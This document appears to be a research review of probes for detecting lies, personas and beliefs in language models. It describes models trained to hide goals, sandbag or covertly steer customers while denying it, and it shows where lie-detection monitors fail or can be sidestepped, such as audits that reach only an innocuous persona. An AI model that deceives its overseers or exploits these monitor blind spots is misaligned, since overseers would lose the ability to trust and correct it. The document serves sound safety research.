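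Two of the detectors were linear or near-linear activation probes. One followed the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the other was trained on activations from the answer to a follow-up question about whether the model had just lied. A third detector used only the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

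| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies | AUROC: trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up question probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction probe kept some ability to rank lies above honest replies, but its threshold became almost useless. Much of this failure would not show in a transfer table that reported only AUROCs. A language model that read the reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies where the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

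A drop like this could come from the new behaviour or from the training. To find out which, Cooney and colleagues used system prompts to make ordinary models conceal the user's gender in the same way. The instruction probe did poorly even on these prompted models, so its drop probably came at least partly from the behaviour itself. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on them, which suggests that its drop came from the training. Other transfer studies should make the same comparison.

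It is also hard to know whether a trained model is lying. If it has only learned to produce a denial whenever it sees a certain question, it may not represent the denial as false, in which case a good lie detector should not flag it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier models with hidden behaviours and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. An audit for sandbagging, such as the auditing games that Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025, also needs control models that perform badly without sandbagging, to measure the detector's false positive rate.

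Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better transfer in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They trained probes on 152,980 transcripts from 28 families of data, in which the context shows whether the model's final statement is false. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each model denied both a goal it had and goals it didn't have. The same denial, word for word, can be true for one model and false for another, so you can't tell from the transcript alone whether it is a lie.

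A probe that combined information from six layers and many tokens reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that concealed the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that underperformed at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this last model may not represent its goal when asked about it, since the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the context contained an example of the hidden behaviour. The probe was a small neural network rather than a linear one, and the training data and follow-up questions also differed from those of Cooney and colleagues. The improvement therefore doesn't show that a single direction would transfer as well, or that more data alone caused the improvement.

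Asking the model whether it had been truthful worked about as well as this probe. After each denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the model's probabilities of answering yes and no. This score had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. For the sleeper agents, asking worked less well than the probe, perhaps because those models had learned to reason explicitly about hiding their goal. The comparison takes little computation, so researchers should include it whenever they claim that a probe reveals something a model is concealing.

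### Probing in persona coordinates

If deception in different situations comes from similar characters, then restricting a probe to the ways in which characters differ might help it transfer. Mahadik and Skapars tested this idea in May 2026, mainly on Llama 3.2-3B. They wrote role prompts in the style of the Assistant Axis for two sets of personas:

| | Deception | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful personas | 8, including a spin doctor, a gatekeeper and a cover-up operator | 5, including a flatterer, a yes-man and an enabler |
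| Harmless personas | 7, including a whistleblower, a fact-checker and an archivist | 5, including a critic, a sceptic and a blunt adviser |
| Instructions per persona | 2 | 2 |
| Shared questions | 10 | 12 |

Each set also included the default assistant. The deception questions focused on omission, for example what to include in a project handoff when past problems matter but make the writer look bad. The sycophancy questions invited flattery, for example by asking the model to confirm that a coworker's criticism came from jealousy.

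The researchers averaged layer 14 activations over each reply and then over all of each persona's replies. They ran principal component analysis on the resulting persona vectors. The first component cleanly separated the harmful personas from the harmless ones, and the default assistant was close to the harmless group. This separation alone is weak evidence, because the researchers chose personas that differed in exactly this way.

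They then used the components as coordinates. For each reply in a separate dataset, they projected the average activation *z* onto the first three components, which replaces thousands of numbers with three scores. They trained logistic regression on those scores:

score = *a*₁(*u*₁·*z*) + *a*₂(*u*₂·*z*) + *a*₃(*u*₃·*z*) + *b*

Rearranging gives (*a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + *a*₃*u*₃)·*z* + *b*, which is still a linear probe, but its direction must be a combination of the three components. Training fits only four numbers, *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃ and *b*. The probe can't use anything that lies entirely outside the persona components, which rules out some quirks of the training set but also some real information.

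Mahadik and Skapars tested the method on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets. The projected probes transferred better than probes trained on the full activations for most pairs of different datasets, with the largest gains where the full-activation probes had done badly. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the projected probes sometimes did worse. This is consistent with the projection removing details that help on one dataset but not on others.

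The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, with good transfer within each cluster and poor transfer between them. Most of the improvement came from pairs of datasets in different clusters. The deception datasets formed no clear clusters. A combined set of coordinates, built from both groups of personas, improved many transfers between deception and sycophancy, which suggests that the harmful personas share something that isn't specific to one type of behaviour.

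Two of the persona directions, the first component and the difference between the average harmful and harmless persona, separated the classes in many of the ten datasets without further training. Since they were computed without labels from the datasets, they could not have been fitted to the datasets' quirks. They could still reflect features that harmful characters share in many settings, such as vagueness or enthusiasm.

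Any method that greatly reduces the number of dimensions might improve transfer, because it limits overfitting. Mahadik and Skapars therefore compared the persona components with a one-dimensional random subspace and with the main components of each training dataset. Three random directions would have been a fairer match for a probe on three persona components. The dataset's own components are the more important control, because using them also discards most dimensions but keeps the directions in which the data varies most. However, they base their main conclusion on the comparison with full activations, which cannot by itself show that the personas are responsible for the gain.

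The study is also small, and some of its test sets are tiny, including one with 22 replies. With 11 replies in each class, an AUROC of about 0.7 has a standard error of around 0.11, so many apparent gains on such a dataset could be due to chance. The only other model tested was Llama 3-8B, and its results are less independent than they seem because, according to an appendix, the persona axes were built using replies from the 3B model. The researchers explored several families of personas, and adding more did not steadily improve the results. A team using this method would have to choose its personas before looking at the test datasets.

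### A preference probe across personas

Researchers can also change the character while measuring the same quantity. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe to predict which tasks the default assistant prefers, then applied it to the same model in other personas. Their main experiment used Gemma-3-27B and six prompted characters: a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that claims to have experiences, and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. The researchers chose these six from a larger set for their distinct preferences.

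Each persona chose between many pairs of tasks, and its choices were used to estimate how much it valued each task. These values were then compared with the scores the assistant's probe gave while the model was in that persona. A positive correlation isn't enough to show that the probe transfers, because two personas may like many of the same tasks. If the mathematician and the assistant agree on most tasks, the scores of a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences would also correlate with the mathematician's.

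The evil persona is the most useful test because its preferences correlated at about −0.15 with the assistant's. A probe that perfectly reproduced the assistant's preferences would therefore also correlate at about −0.15 with the evil persona's. The probe's actual correlation with them was about 0.24, so it partly followed the evil persona's preferences, even though it had been trained without any persona prompt. But it predicted them poorly, accounting for only about 6% of the variation.

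Smaller changes to a character also affected the score. The researchers gave the model a ten-sentence biography and edited one sentence, for example from a love of a subject to a dislike of it. They measured how much the probe score changed for each of 50 tasks. The task related to the edited sentence had the largest change in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen-3.5-122B. A probe that detected only the type of task would have given each task the same score with both biographies.

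Gilg and colleagues also trained a probe on each of the seven personas, including the assistant, and applied it to the other six. In all 42 transfers, the probe's scores correlated more strongly with the new persona's preferences than the original persona's preferences did. The transfer correlation averaged about 0.44, but it often depended on which of the two personas the probe was trained on. For the evil persona and the mathematician, the correlations in the two directions differed by 0.45.

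The table also shows that a probe's accuracy on its training persona is a poor predictor of how well it transfers to others. The slacker's probe predicted its own persona best but transferred worst, and the contrarian's did the reverse. With the total number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, training on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71. Researchers who want a probe to transfer should therefore add personas before collecting more tasks for the same one.

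The probes remained biased towards the personas they were trained on. Across 30 transfers between personas other than the assistant, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the preferences of the training persona, but only 0.43 with those of the persona being tested. The predictions did not seem biased towards the assistant's preferences in particular, so the results do not support the idea that every character has the assistant's preferences underneath.

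In an earlier abstract, Gilg and colleagues described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". In the revised version of October 2026, they claim only that some preference information transfers across the prompted personas they tested, which fits the evidence better. Transfer between Qwen-3.5-122B's default assistant and a version the researchers had trained to be sadistic was close to zero in both directions, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. Probes tested on the persona they were trained on had reached 0.94 and 0.71.

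Transfer can still work when a persona comes from training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant's probe beat the preference baseline for all eleven trained characters, including a malicious one, although the researchers chose the best layer for each character. The Qwen model was larger and had different training data and a different persona, any of which could explain why transfer failed there. The sadist is the more worrying case for monitoring because it most resembles a model that has become harmful without being asked to.

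### Shared signals and the active persona

A probe that works in every persona measures something the personas share, so its score doesn't identify which persona is active. For example, a preference probe might give a high score to a poem that the assistant would enjoy writing or to a threat that the Damien Kross persona would enjoy writing. Someone who knew the task was a threat could infer that the assistant persona was probably not active, but they would be relying mostly on the task and what the assistant usually likes.

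Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a lie-detection probe on a model they had trained to steer enterprise customers towards renting computer chips from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with free-tier customers, but it told both groups that it had no hidden goal. With a threshold that wrongly flagged about 2% of honest denials, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free-tier customers. The researchers suggest that the model has a separate free-tier persona, which in a sense believes that it has no hidden goal.

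On this interpretation, the probe correctly did not flag the free-tier denials, because they weren't lies for the persona that gave them. But an auditor who tested only the free tier would have found no sign of the goal. Before relying on a low score, auditors need another way to check whether they have reached the persona that would misbehave, because a lie detector can't show this.

A probe for the active persona should give the same score when that persona switches from discussing food to discussing law, or from telling the truth to lying, and a different score when another persona gives the same answer. Researchers should therefore test it on whole topics and behaviours left out of training, and include pairs in which two personas do the same thing, such as a pirate and an assistant who both give an honest answer about the law. A lie detector should instead detect lying whichever persona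 is active, so researchers should test it on whole personas left out of training.

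## Interpreting score changes in conversation and role-play

Even a probe that transfers well to new topics and personas gives only a number for each reply. When that number changes during a conversation, the model may have switched modes, moved partway towards another mode, or started writing about something else. Suppose a pirate probe gives scores near 0 for ten replies and near 2 for the next ten. The model may have started playing a pirate at the eleventh reply, or the score may have risen only because the user asked about Caribbean trade routes and the replies now mention ships.

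### Signs of a mode switch

If the model switched between two modes, its scores should form two clusters with few replies near 1, whereas a graded shift would produce many near 1. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin propose that personas are separate regions of activation space that a model tends to enter and stay in. Their candidates are the assistant, an evil persona and "Aura", a character that describes itself as conscious. They cite evidence that models reach the evil region from different starting points and are hard to move out of it, but they don't count how many replies fall between regions. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) tests for clusters, but for wrong answers rather than personas. The researchers grouped 61 prompts and found soft rather than sharp boundaries between the groups.

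Averaging scores over many conversations can make abrupt switches look like gradual drift. Lu and colleagues, for example, reported drift along the Assistant Axis as an average over many conversations. Suppose the score in each of ten conversations drops from 3 to 0 in a single turn, at turn 2 in the first conversation, turn 3 in the second, and so on up to turn 11. The average then falls by 0.3 per turn, although no conversation changed gradually. Researchers need to look at individual conversations to distinguish gradual drift from abrupt switches.

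To be useful for monitoring, the score must also change before the behaviour does. Researchers could test this by asking judges who can't see the scores to mark the turn where the behaviour changes, then comparing it with the turn where the score shifts. Lu and colleagues came closest to this test by showing that the score of one reply predicts whether the model answers the next question harmfully. However, the same role prompt preceded both replies, so it could have caused both the low score and the harmful answer.

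A mode should persist after the request that triggered it. If a user asks for a pirate joke and then for help with a tax form, a pirate mode would carry over to the tax form, whereas a change of topic would end with the joke. But persistent behaviour is not enough to show a persistent internal state, because the model's earlier text remains in its context. In *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), researchers altered a single neuron's activation to make a model write in another language, and the model mostly kept to that language after they stopped. Text alone was enough to sustain the change. When the researchers supplied an opening in that language without altering the neuron, the model continued in it on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none of 12 after an ordinary opening.

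A mode shapes many kinds of behaviour, so switching modes should also change several unrelated behaviours together. *Don't Ask* (2026) tracked four probe scores over ten turns in eight models. On average, wellbeing, interest and focus fell by 0.63, 0.51 and 0.33 standard deviations, and impulsivity rose by 0.64. But the largest changes came between the first and second turns, and focus barely changed afterwards. The longer context before each later reply may have changed the scores together, without any change of mode. Emergent misalignment is a clearer case of unrelated behaviours changing together, but the comparison there is between a model before and after training, not between two points in a conversation.

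### Factuality scores that reverse

A score can also change sign while the facts it is supposed to track stay the same. In January 2026, Lampinen, Li and colleagues demonstrated this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, filled in each possible answer, and recorded the activation at the word "yes" or "no". They then fitted a logistic regression probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. For a set of questions, they summarised the probe's performance as a margin:

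margin = Σ [*φ*(*q*, *a*⁺) − *φ*(*q*, *a*⁻)]

Here *φ* is the probe's score, *a*⁺ is the factual answer to question *q*, and *a*⁻ is the other answer. For the question "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", if "no" scores 3 and "yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative margin means the probe tends to rank false answers as more factual than true ones.

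In the researchers' first test, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted replies included the claim that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. By the end of this short exchange, the margin on new questions was negative. The same happened to a probe for ethical and unethical answers. The first probe had probably learned to detect the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one.

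Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled according to which answers were factually true. To fit this larger set, a probe had to identify true answers in both the original and the opposite-day examples. Jayabahu similarly separated truth from the expected answer by training on conversations with both allies and rivals. Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two longer conversations to Gemma, which had not written either of them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious, and in the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

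The improved probe's readings still reversed on questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same on generic questions. Gemma's answers followed the same pattern. The table shows the share of these answers that matched the researchers' answer key.

| Questions | Empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
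| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The answer key for the consciousness questions is disputable because it counts a denial of subjective experience as factual. But the margin also reversed on the chakras questions, whose answers are less disputable.

The scores changed in a similar way when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation instead of having it written in advance. The researchers kept the user's side as similar as possible. They also replayed an argument, scripted by a large language model, in which one AI claims to be conscious and another denies it. After a few turns, the factuality scores swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing.

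Stories had a much weaker effect. The scores hardly moved after a user requested and received a story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma moved them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. A conversation attributes statements to the model itself, whereas a requested story is plainly fiction. Topic alone explains this difference poorly, because the story about the conscious model and the consciousness conversation have much the same topic.

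The shift was also partly reversible. When the researchers added one exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier claims, the margin on the chakras questions moved substantially back towards the true answers but remained negative. So the scores follow the role closely enough to change within a turn. Readings on generic questions stayed steady, which is evidence against a general change in what the model represents as true. But the drop in identity answers after the chakras conversation suggests that the change spread somewhat beyond its topic.

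### A changed state or a changed meaning

A reversal like this has two possible explanations. The direction may still encode what the model treats as true, with the model now treating different claims as true. Or the probe's score may no longer indicate factuality in this context.

The generic questions rule out a wholesale reversal of the direction, but the direction could still encode what the current speaker would assert. The questions can't detect this, because an assistant and a spiritual guide would both say that sound cannot cross a vacuum and would disagree only about chakras. The opposite-day examples should have made the probe less dependent on the speaker, but they cover just one way a speaker can depart from the truth.

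A steering test by Lampinen and colleagues gives some support to the view that the direction's meaning changes. They steered along a related direction, fitted at the token before the answer. On the chakras questions, this pushed the model towards "yes" in an empty context but towards "no" after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, the effect stayed the same. The distinction matters less for a monitor, because a false claim about chakras can score as factual under either reading.

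*Not One Belief* (2026) describes a probe fitted to predict whether a model's first answer to a question was correct. The researchers then used the probe on later turns without changing its weights. After the user's next message, the score rose when the model corrected a wrong answer, but also when it kept a wrong one. They conclude that the probe's score on later turns tracks the answer the model keeps, rather than whether that answer is correct.

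Researchers can check whether a probe's score has changed meaning by comparing a frozen probe with one refitted in the new context, but neither probe is guaranteed to be right. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals. A truth probe fitted on conversations with allies under one version, then frozen and tested on conversations with rivals under the other 14, had an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000. Probes refitted for each version had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000. Under one version, both probes classified held-out ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. A researcher who used only the refitted probe would have concluded that the wording of the instruction reversed the model's representation of truth.

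Frozen probes failed in a different test by Jayabahu, who trained them on a game whose prompt states the secret value and then applied them to a version in which Gemma-2-9B had to infer the value by comparing two numbers. Their scores fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000, so the information was still present but no longer along the original direction. Reporting both frozen and refitted scores makes it easier to tell whether the model or the measurement has changed.

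Another check is to repeat the probe's original validation later in the conversation. *Don't Ask* instructed models to adopt opposite states, such as high and low interest, and tested whether the probes still told them apart on turns 2 to 10. The probes did so in all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was statistically significant in 31. But the gap for interest shrank from 3.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, and the gap for impulsivity from 2.5 to 1.9. The probes kept their basic meaning but became less sensitive, so equal changes in score at different turns may not reflect equal changes in state. The check also relies on instructed states, so the instruction leak could affect its results.

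### Truth probes under role-play

Anyone using a probe to detect lies in role-play must decide whether to judge statements by the character's beliefs or the default assistant's. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski et al.) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, even if the character would believe it. The paper's reason is that a user who is told the Moon landing was staged receives the same misinformation whether or not the model was playing a conspiracy theorist.

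Researchers collected 8,916 replies from three models to simple factual questions. The models answered as the default assistant and as one of 15 personas who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. When each reply followed the prompt that had produced it, most of the eight older probes distinguished true from false replies well on Llama 3.3 70B. However, the false replies could be identified from the prompt alone. The researchers removed this clue by placing the true and the false reply after the same persona prompt. The table shows AUROCs for four of the older probes and a new one.

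| What the probe learned from | Each reply after its own prompt | Both replies after the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false replies to the same messages | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| The new training set | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Two of these probes went from good performance to worse than guessing, while two others barely changed. The model and the replies were the same for every probe, so the failures must come from what the probes had learned. After a persona prompt, the false reply is more likely than the true one and also complies with the prompt. A probe that partly tracks likelihood or compliance will then score the false reply above the true one.

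The researchers tested for compliance with questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" and an instruction to use square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the older probes scored below 0.4 on this test, and the exception tended to rank answers backwards on other tests.

Von Klinski and colleagues built the new probe from simple facts, adding prompts that demand a false answer but still labelling answers by their truth. The probe stayed above 0.9 in all three models, with both the original prompts and shared persona prompts. So a model playing a flat-earther still carries linearly readable information about the answer it would give as the assistant.

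It is less clear whether the new probe would still work in a long conversation, because its tests used single short replies about well-known facts. Lampinen and colleagues also trained their probe on deliberately inverted answers, but its scores still reversed after the chakras conversation. The length of the conversation, the subject of the questions or the variety of the training data could explain the difference. Running the new probe on that conversation would be a direct test. Other confounds probably remain, since on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the tests for likelihood, compliance and persona belief but scored only 0.171 with shared persona prompts.

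### Historical personas and their false beliefs

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether a model playing a historical figure, such as Charles Darwin, begins to represent that figure's mistakes as true. The study compared false statements that Darwin would have believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with false statements on matching topics that he would have rejected. Because both kinds are false today, a probe for truth alone should give them similar scores. The study covered 15 historical personas, with 120 statements of each kind per persona.

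Comparing score changes across types of statement matters because a persona can lower every score at once. When a system prompt gave Llama 3.3 70B a historical persona, the average raw score at layer 30 fell by 0.91 for false statements the persona would believe, by 1.88 for false statements it would reject, and by 2.38 for simple truths accepted in every era. Scores for the believed falsehoods fell the least, but viewed alone, that drop would suggest that the model had become more sceptical of them.

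Some of this relative protection comes from biographical text in general. In another experiment, the researchers put 32 facts about a persona's life in the context without naming the persona. The believed falsehoods gained 0.88 relative to the rejected ones. The gain was 0.67 with facts about other people's lives and about 0.33 with encyclopedia-style facts. On Qwen 3 8B, only the matching biographies produced a gain, so this general effect depends on the model.

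The main comparison is between three kinds of training. Persona fine-tuning used 300 question-and-answer pairs written in character. Character training taught the model to prefer replies that followed a written constitution for the persona, then trained it on self-descriptions in character. The third kind used bad medical advice, and the model became emergently misaligned.

Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled all the scores to a common scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1. If false and true statements average −2 and 2 on the raw scale, a rise from −2 to −1.8 is a lift of 0.05. To test how firmly each model held its claims, they also placed a false claim in the model's previous reply and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim.

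| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Lift towards "true" | Claims defended | Follow-up answers that fit the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Models fine-tuned on a persona spoke fluently in character but usually withdrew their false claims when challenged. They identified themselves as the persona in 98% of replies to identity questions and often stayed in character while withdrawing a claim, so they had adopted the persona. What a model says about itself can therefore change with almost no change in its truth scores or its commitment to false claims.

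The probe scores and the behaviour agree less well for the other two, character training and emergent misalignment. Character training led to slightly more defended claims than emergent misalignment, but less than half the lift in probe score. The figures are also less comparable than they appear in the table. The misaligned model's lift of 0.28 is an average over two of its 13 categories of statement, denial of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible, which rose the most. Its 56% rate of defended claims covers all 13 categories, whose average lift is about 0.11. The misaligned model also defended plain factual errors at high rates, so part of its behaviour was a general reluctance to back down from false claims.

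The choice of layer also matters. On Llama, the original probe fell to chance on chat-formatted statements at layers 24 to 30 but reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. The 0.12 for character training comes from layer 30, while the 0.28 for emergent misalignment comes from layer 56. At layer 56, believed falsehoods gained 0.20 relative to rejected ones after character training, and persona fine-tuning had almost no effect. Comparing all three at layer 56 leaves their order unchanged, but character training looks much closer to emergent misalignment.

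The amount of training doesn't explain the gap. Two Llama models were each trained on 7,049 examples with otherwise matched settings. The one trained to speak as Ada Lovelace had a lift of 0.17 and defended 3% of its false claims, while the one trained on bad medical advice had a lift of 0.44 and defended 46%.

### Refitting a probe after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a direction that encoded truth before training may encode it less well afterwards. At layer 56 in Llama, the truth directions fitted before and after emergent misalignment had a cosine similarity of about 0.58. Suppose true and false statements differ by 10 units along the old direction before training. If training rotates that difference until its cosine with the old direction is 0.58, without changing its length, the old probe will measure only 5.8 units. Some of the apparent change in belief would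 then come from the old probe matching the new truth direction less closely.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so Sturgeon and colleagues refitted the probe on each fine-tuned model's activations and reset the scale so that 0 again corresponded to false statements and 1 to true ones. They kept the original probe for prompts and in-context facts, which don't change the weights.

A refitted probe may pick up something other than truth. As a check, they scored the misaligned model with the old direction and scale. The lift for atrocity denial rose from 0.29 to 0.48, so refitting did not create the effect.

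The result for character training depends more on the method. At layer 56, believed falsehoods gained 0.20 relative to rejected ones with the refitted probe, 0.04 with the old probe, and 0.39 when the researchers kept the old direction and reset only the scale. All three gains are positive, but their size depends heavily on what counts as 0 and 1 after training.

The degree to which the truth direction rotates is a poor measure of how deeply a model has adopted a worldview, because character training rotated it more than emergent misalignment did. Sturgeon and colleagues take the rotation under emergent misalignment as a sign of a deeper change than role-play, because the similarity after persona fine-tuning was about 0.97, but that figure comes from layer 30. At layer 56, the similarity was 0.82 after persona fine-tuning and only 0.40 after character training.

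### Stored activations and the latest message

A fine-tuned persona persists because the weights have changed, but a persona adopted during a conversation can persist only through the context. In April 2026, Beckmann and Butlin tested whether it persists through the words alone or also through the activations the model computes from them. When a model processes a token, each attention layer stores vectors that the model uses when processing later tokens. Researchers can edit these vectors without changing the transcript.

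Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the assistant gradually becomes Aura. They steered the stored vectors by about 15% along the Assistant Axis, at layers 32 to 47 and only at the tokens of the assistant's replies. When they then asked "who are you?" ten times, the unsteered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the steered model always called itself a "language model". They also asked 12 other questions about experience, morality and safety, and had a judge rate the answers from 0 (fully assistant) to 9 (fully Aura). Steering lowered the average rating from 5.5 to 2.1.

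The words were identical in both conditions, so the model's identity must have come partly from the stored activations. This is better evidence for a persistent internal state than behaviour alone. But all ten answers followed the same conversation, so the result is stable under repeated sampling but untested on other conversations. Later tokens that attend to the edited vectors also pick up some of the assistant direction, so the edit is an indirect form of steering. The experiment shows that stored activations can carry a persona, but not how much they contribute in an ordinary conversation. Edits of equal size in random directions would help show how specific the effect is.

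A second experiment suggests that the persona isn't active throughout the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin applied activation capping only while the model wrote its replies, which kept those replies near the assistant end of the axis. During the user's messages, the scores were nearly the same with and without the cap. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user while it reads a message, and recovers its own persona when it replies. A monitor should therefore separate the scores of user messages from those of replies. The same concern applies to Sturgeon and colleagues' results because they placed their statements in user messages, although they report that moving the statements to the assistant's side did not significantly change the results.

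The stored-activation result can be reconciled with Lu and colleagues' finding that a reply's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the latest user message. The two seem to conflict because editing the record of earlier replies should have little effect if each message sets the position afresh. But "who are you?" contains almost no information about who should answer, so the model has to rely on the history, while a request for a checklist calls for an assistant whatever came before. In Lu and colleagues' data, each message also grew out of the conversation so far, so the latest message's effect includes some of the history's influence.

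An accident with a deployed agent shows how conversation history and the latest message can interact. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and had begun to refer to Paul as someone else. The software kept the conversation history but supplied the persona in the system prompt only on the first turn. None of 20 test sessions failed when Fraile Navarro restored the persona prompt on every turn, compared with 37 of 40 without it.

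The conversation history could sustain the persona, but one message with no bearing on Paul's identity was usually enough to end it. When the agent was tested just after talking with a person, in a conversation with many references to the persona, it stayed in character in all 20 sessions without the prompt. When it was tested just after a single automated status check, it spoke of Paul as someone else in eight of ten sessions. The two kinds of exchange differed in both content and form, so it is unclear which mattered.

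The change could also go unnoticed in ordinary conversation. When the user's message did not mention Paul by name, all ten agents without the persona prompt responded normally, but identified themselves as Claude when asked. Someone who judged persistence by normal-looking replies would have concluded that the persona had survived. Fraile Navarro did not record activations, and Claude's are not public, but repeating the experiment on an open model would show whether a persona probe detects a reversion that ordinary replies don't reveal.

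Such an experiment could also measure how much the history and the latest message each contribute to the score. Researchers could take two histories, one that ends in the Aura persona and one about coding, and follow each with the same final messages, such as "Who are you?" and "Write a function that sorts a list." If the score differs between histories only for "Who are you?", the persona returns only when the latest message prompts it. If the score also differs for the sorting task, the persona persists without such a prompt.

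Behaviour needs to be measured separately from the score. In Lu and colleagues' insider-trading role-play, the score had returned to the assistant's range before the model failed to refuse the passport request in half of the rollouts. Without the refusal rate for the same request in a fresh conversation, we cannot tell whether the earlier role was still affecting the model after the score recovered.

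## Intervening on the direction to test its effect on behaviour

A probe's score can correlate with a model's behaviour throughout a conversation without measuring anything that causes the behaviour. To find out whether the model uses the information a probe detects, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction and observe what the model writes.

### What steering and ablation test

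Steering tests whether adding a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, at least at the strength used. Ablation, as in the removal experiment by Elazar and colleagues, tests whether the direction is necessary by removing it and checking whether the behaviour stops.

A direction can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose activations have three entries, (*a*, *b*, *c*), and the later layers produce pirate speech with strength 2*a* + 3*c*, so *b* has no effect. Assistant replies have activation (0, 0, 0) and pirate replies have (2, 2, 0).

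| Entry | Separates the two modes? | Pirate strength after adding 2 to an assistant reply | Pirate strength after setting it to 0 in a pirate reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Yes | 0 → 4 | 4 → 0 |
| *b* | Yes | 0 → 0 | 4 → 4 |
| *c* | No | 0 → 6 | 4 → 4 |

Entry *b* predicts the mode perfectly, perhaps because it registers the word "pirate" in the system prompt, but the model doesn't use it. Entry *c* is always 0 in ordinary replies, so it can't be what normally makes the model talk like a pirate, yet steering along it works better than steering along *a*. A successful steering experiment therefore doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to produce the behaviour.

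The difference of means is (2, 2, 0), which mixes the cause with the by-product. Removing this direction stops pirate speech in the replies used to compute it. But if a prompt produces a pirate voice without using the word "pirate", the activation might be (2, 0, 0). Removing the same direction then leaves (1, −1, 0), and the strength falls only from 4 to 2. If ablation only partly works, the model may have a second route to the behaviour, or the direction may be tilted towards a confound.

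### The gap between decoding and use

*Decodability is Not Causality* measures this gap for a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers instructed the model to answer incorrectly, and it replied "True" or "False" to factual statements. They then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. That is more than chance would produce (fewer than one), but most of the features the probe weighted heavily had little influence on the answer.

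Removing features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's answer changed the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe-only features changed the probe's score the most, so a monitor would have registered a large change even though few of the model's answers changed. The shared features changed more answers partly because the researchers had chosen them for their influence on the answer. Removing them didn't make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", regardless of whether the statement was true.

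Kutluozen and colleagues proved in October 2026 that even random features can support an accurate probe if there are enough of them. They therefore recommend predicting the activations from the property, to measure how much of the activations' variance the property explains. In their simulation, the property explained 99% of the variance in a trained network and about 20% in a random one. In a pretrained image model, a probe recovered the positions of objects in a picture with an R² of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in activations.

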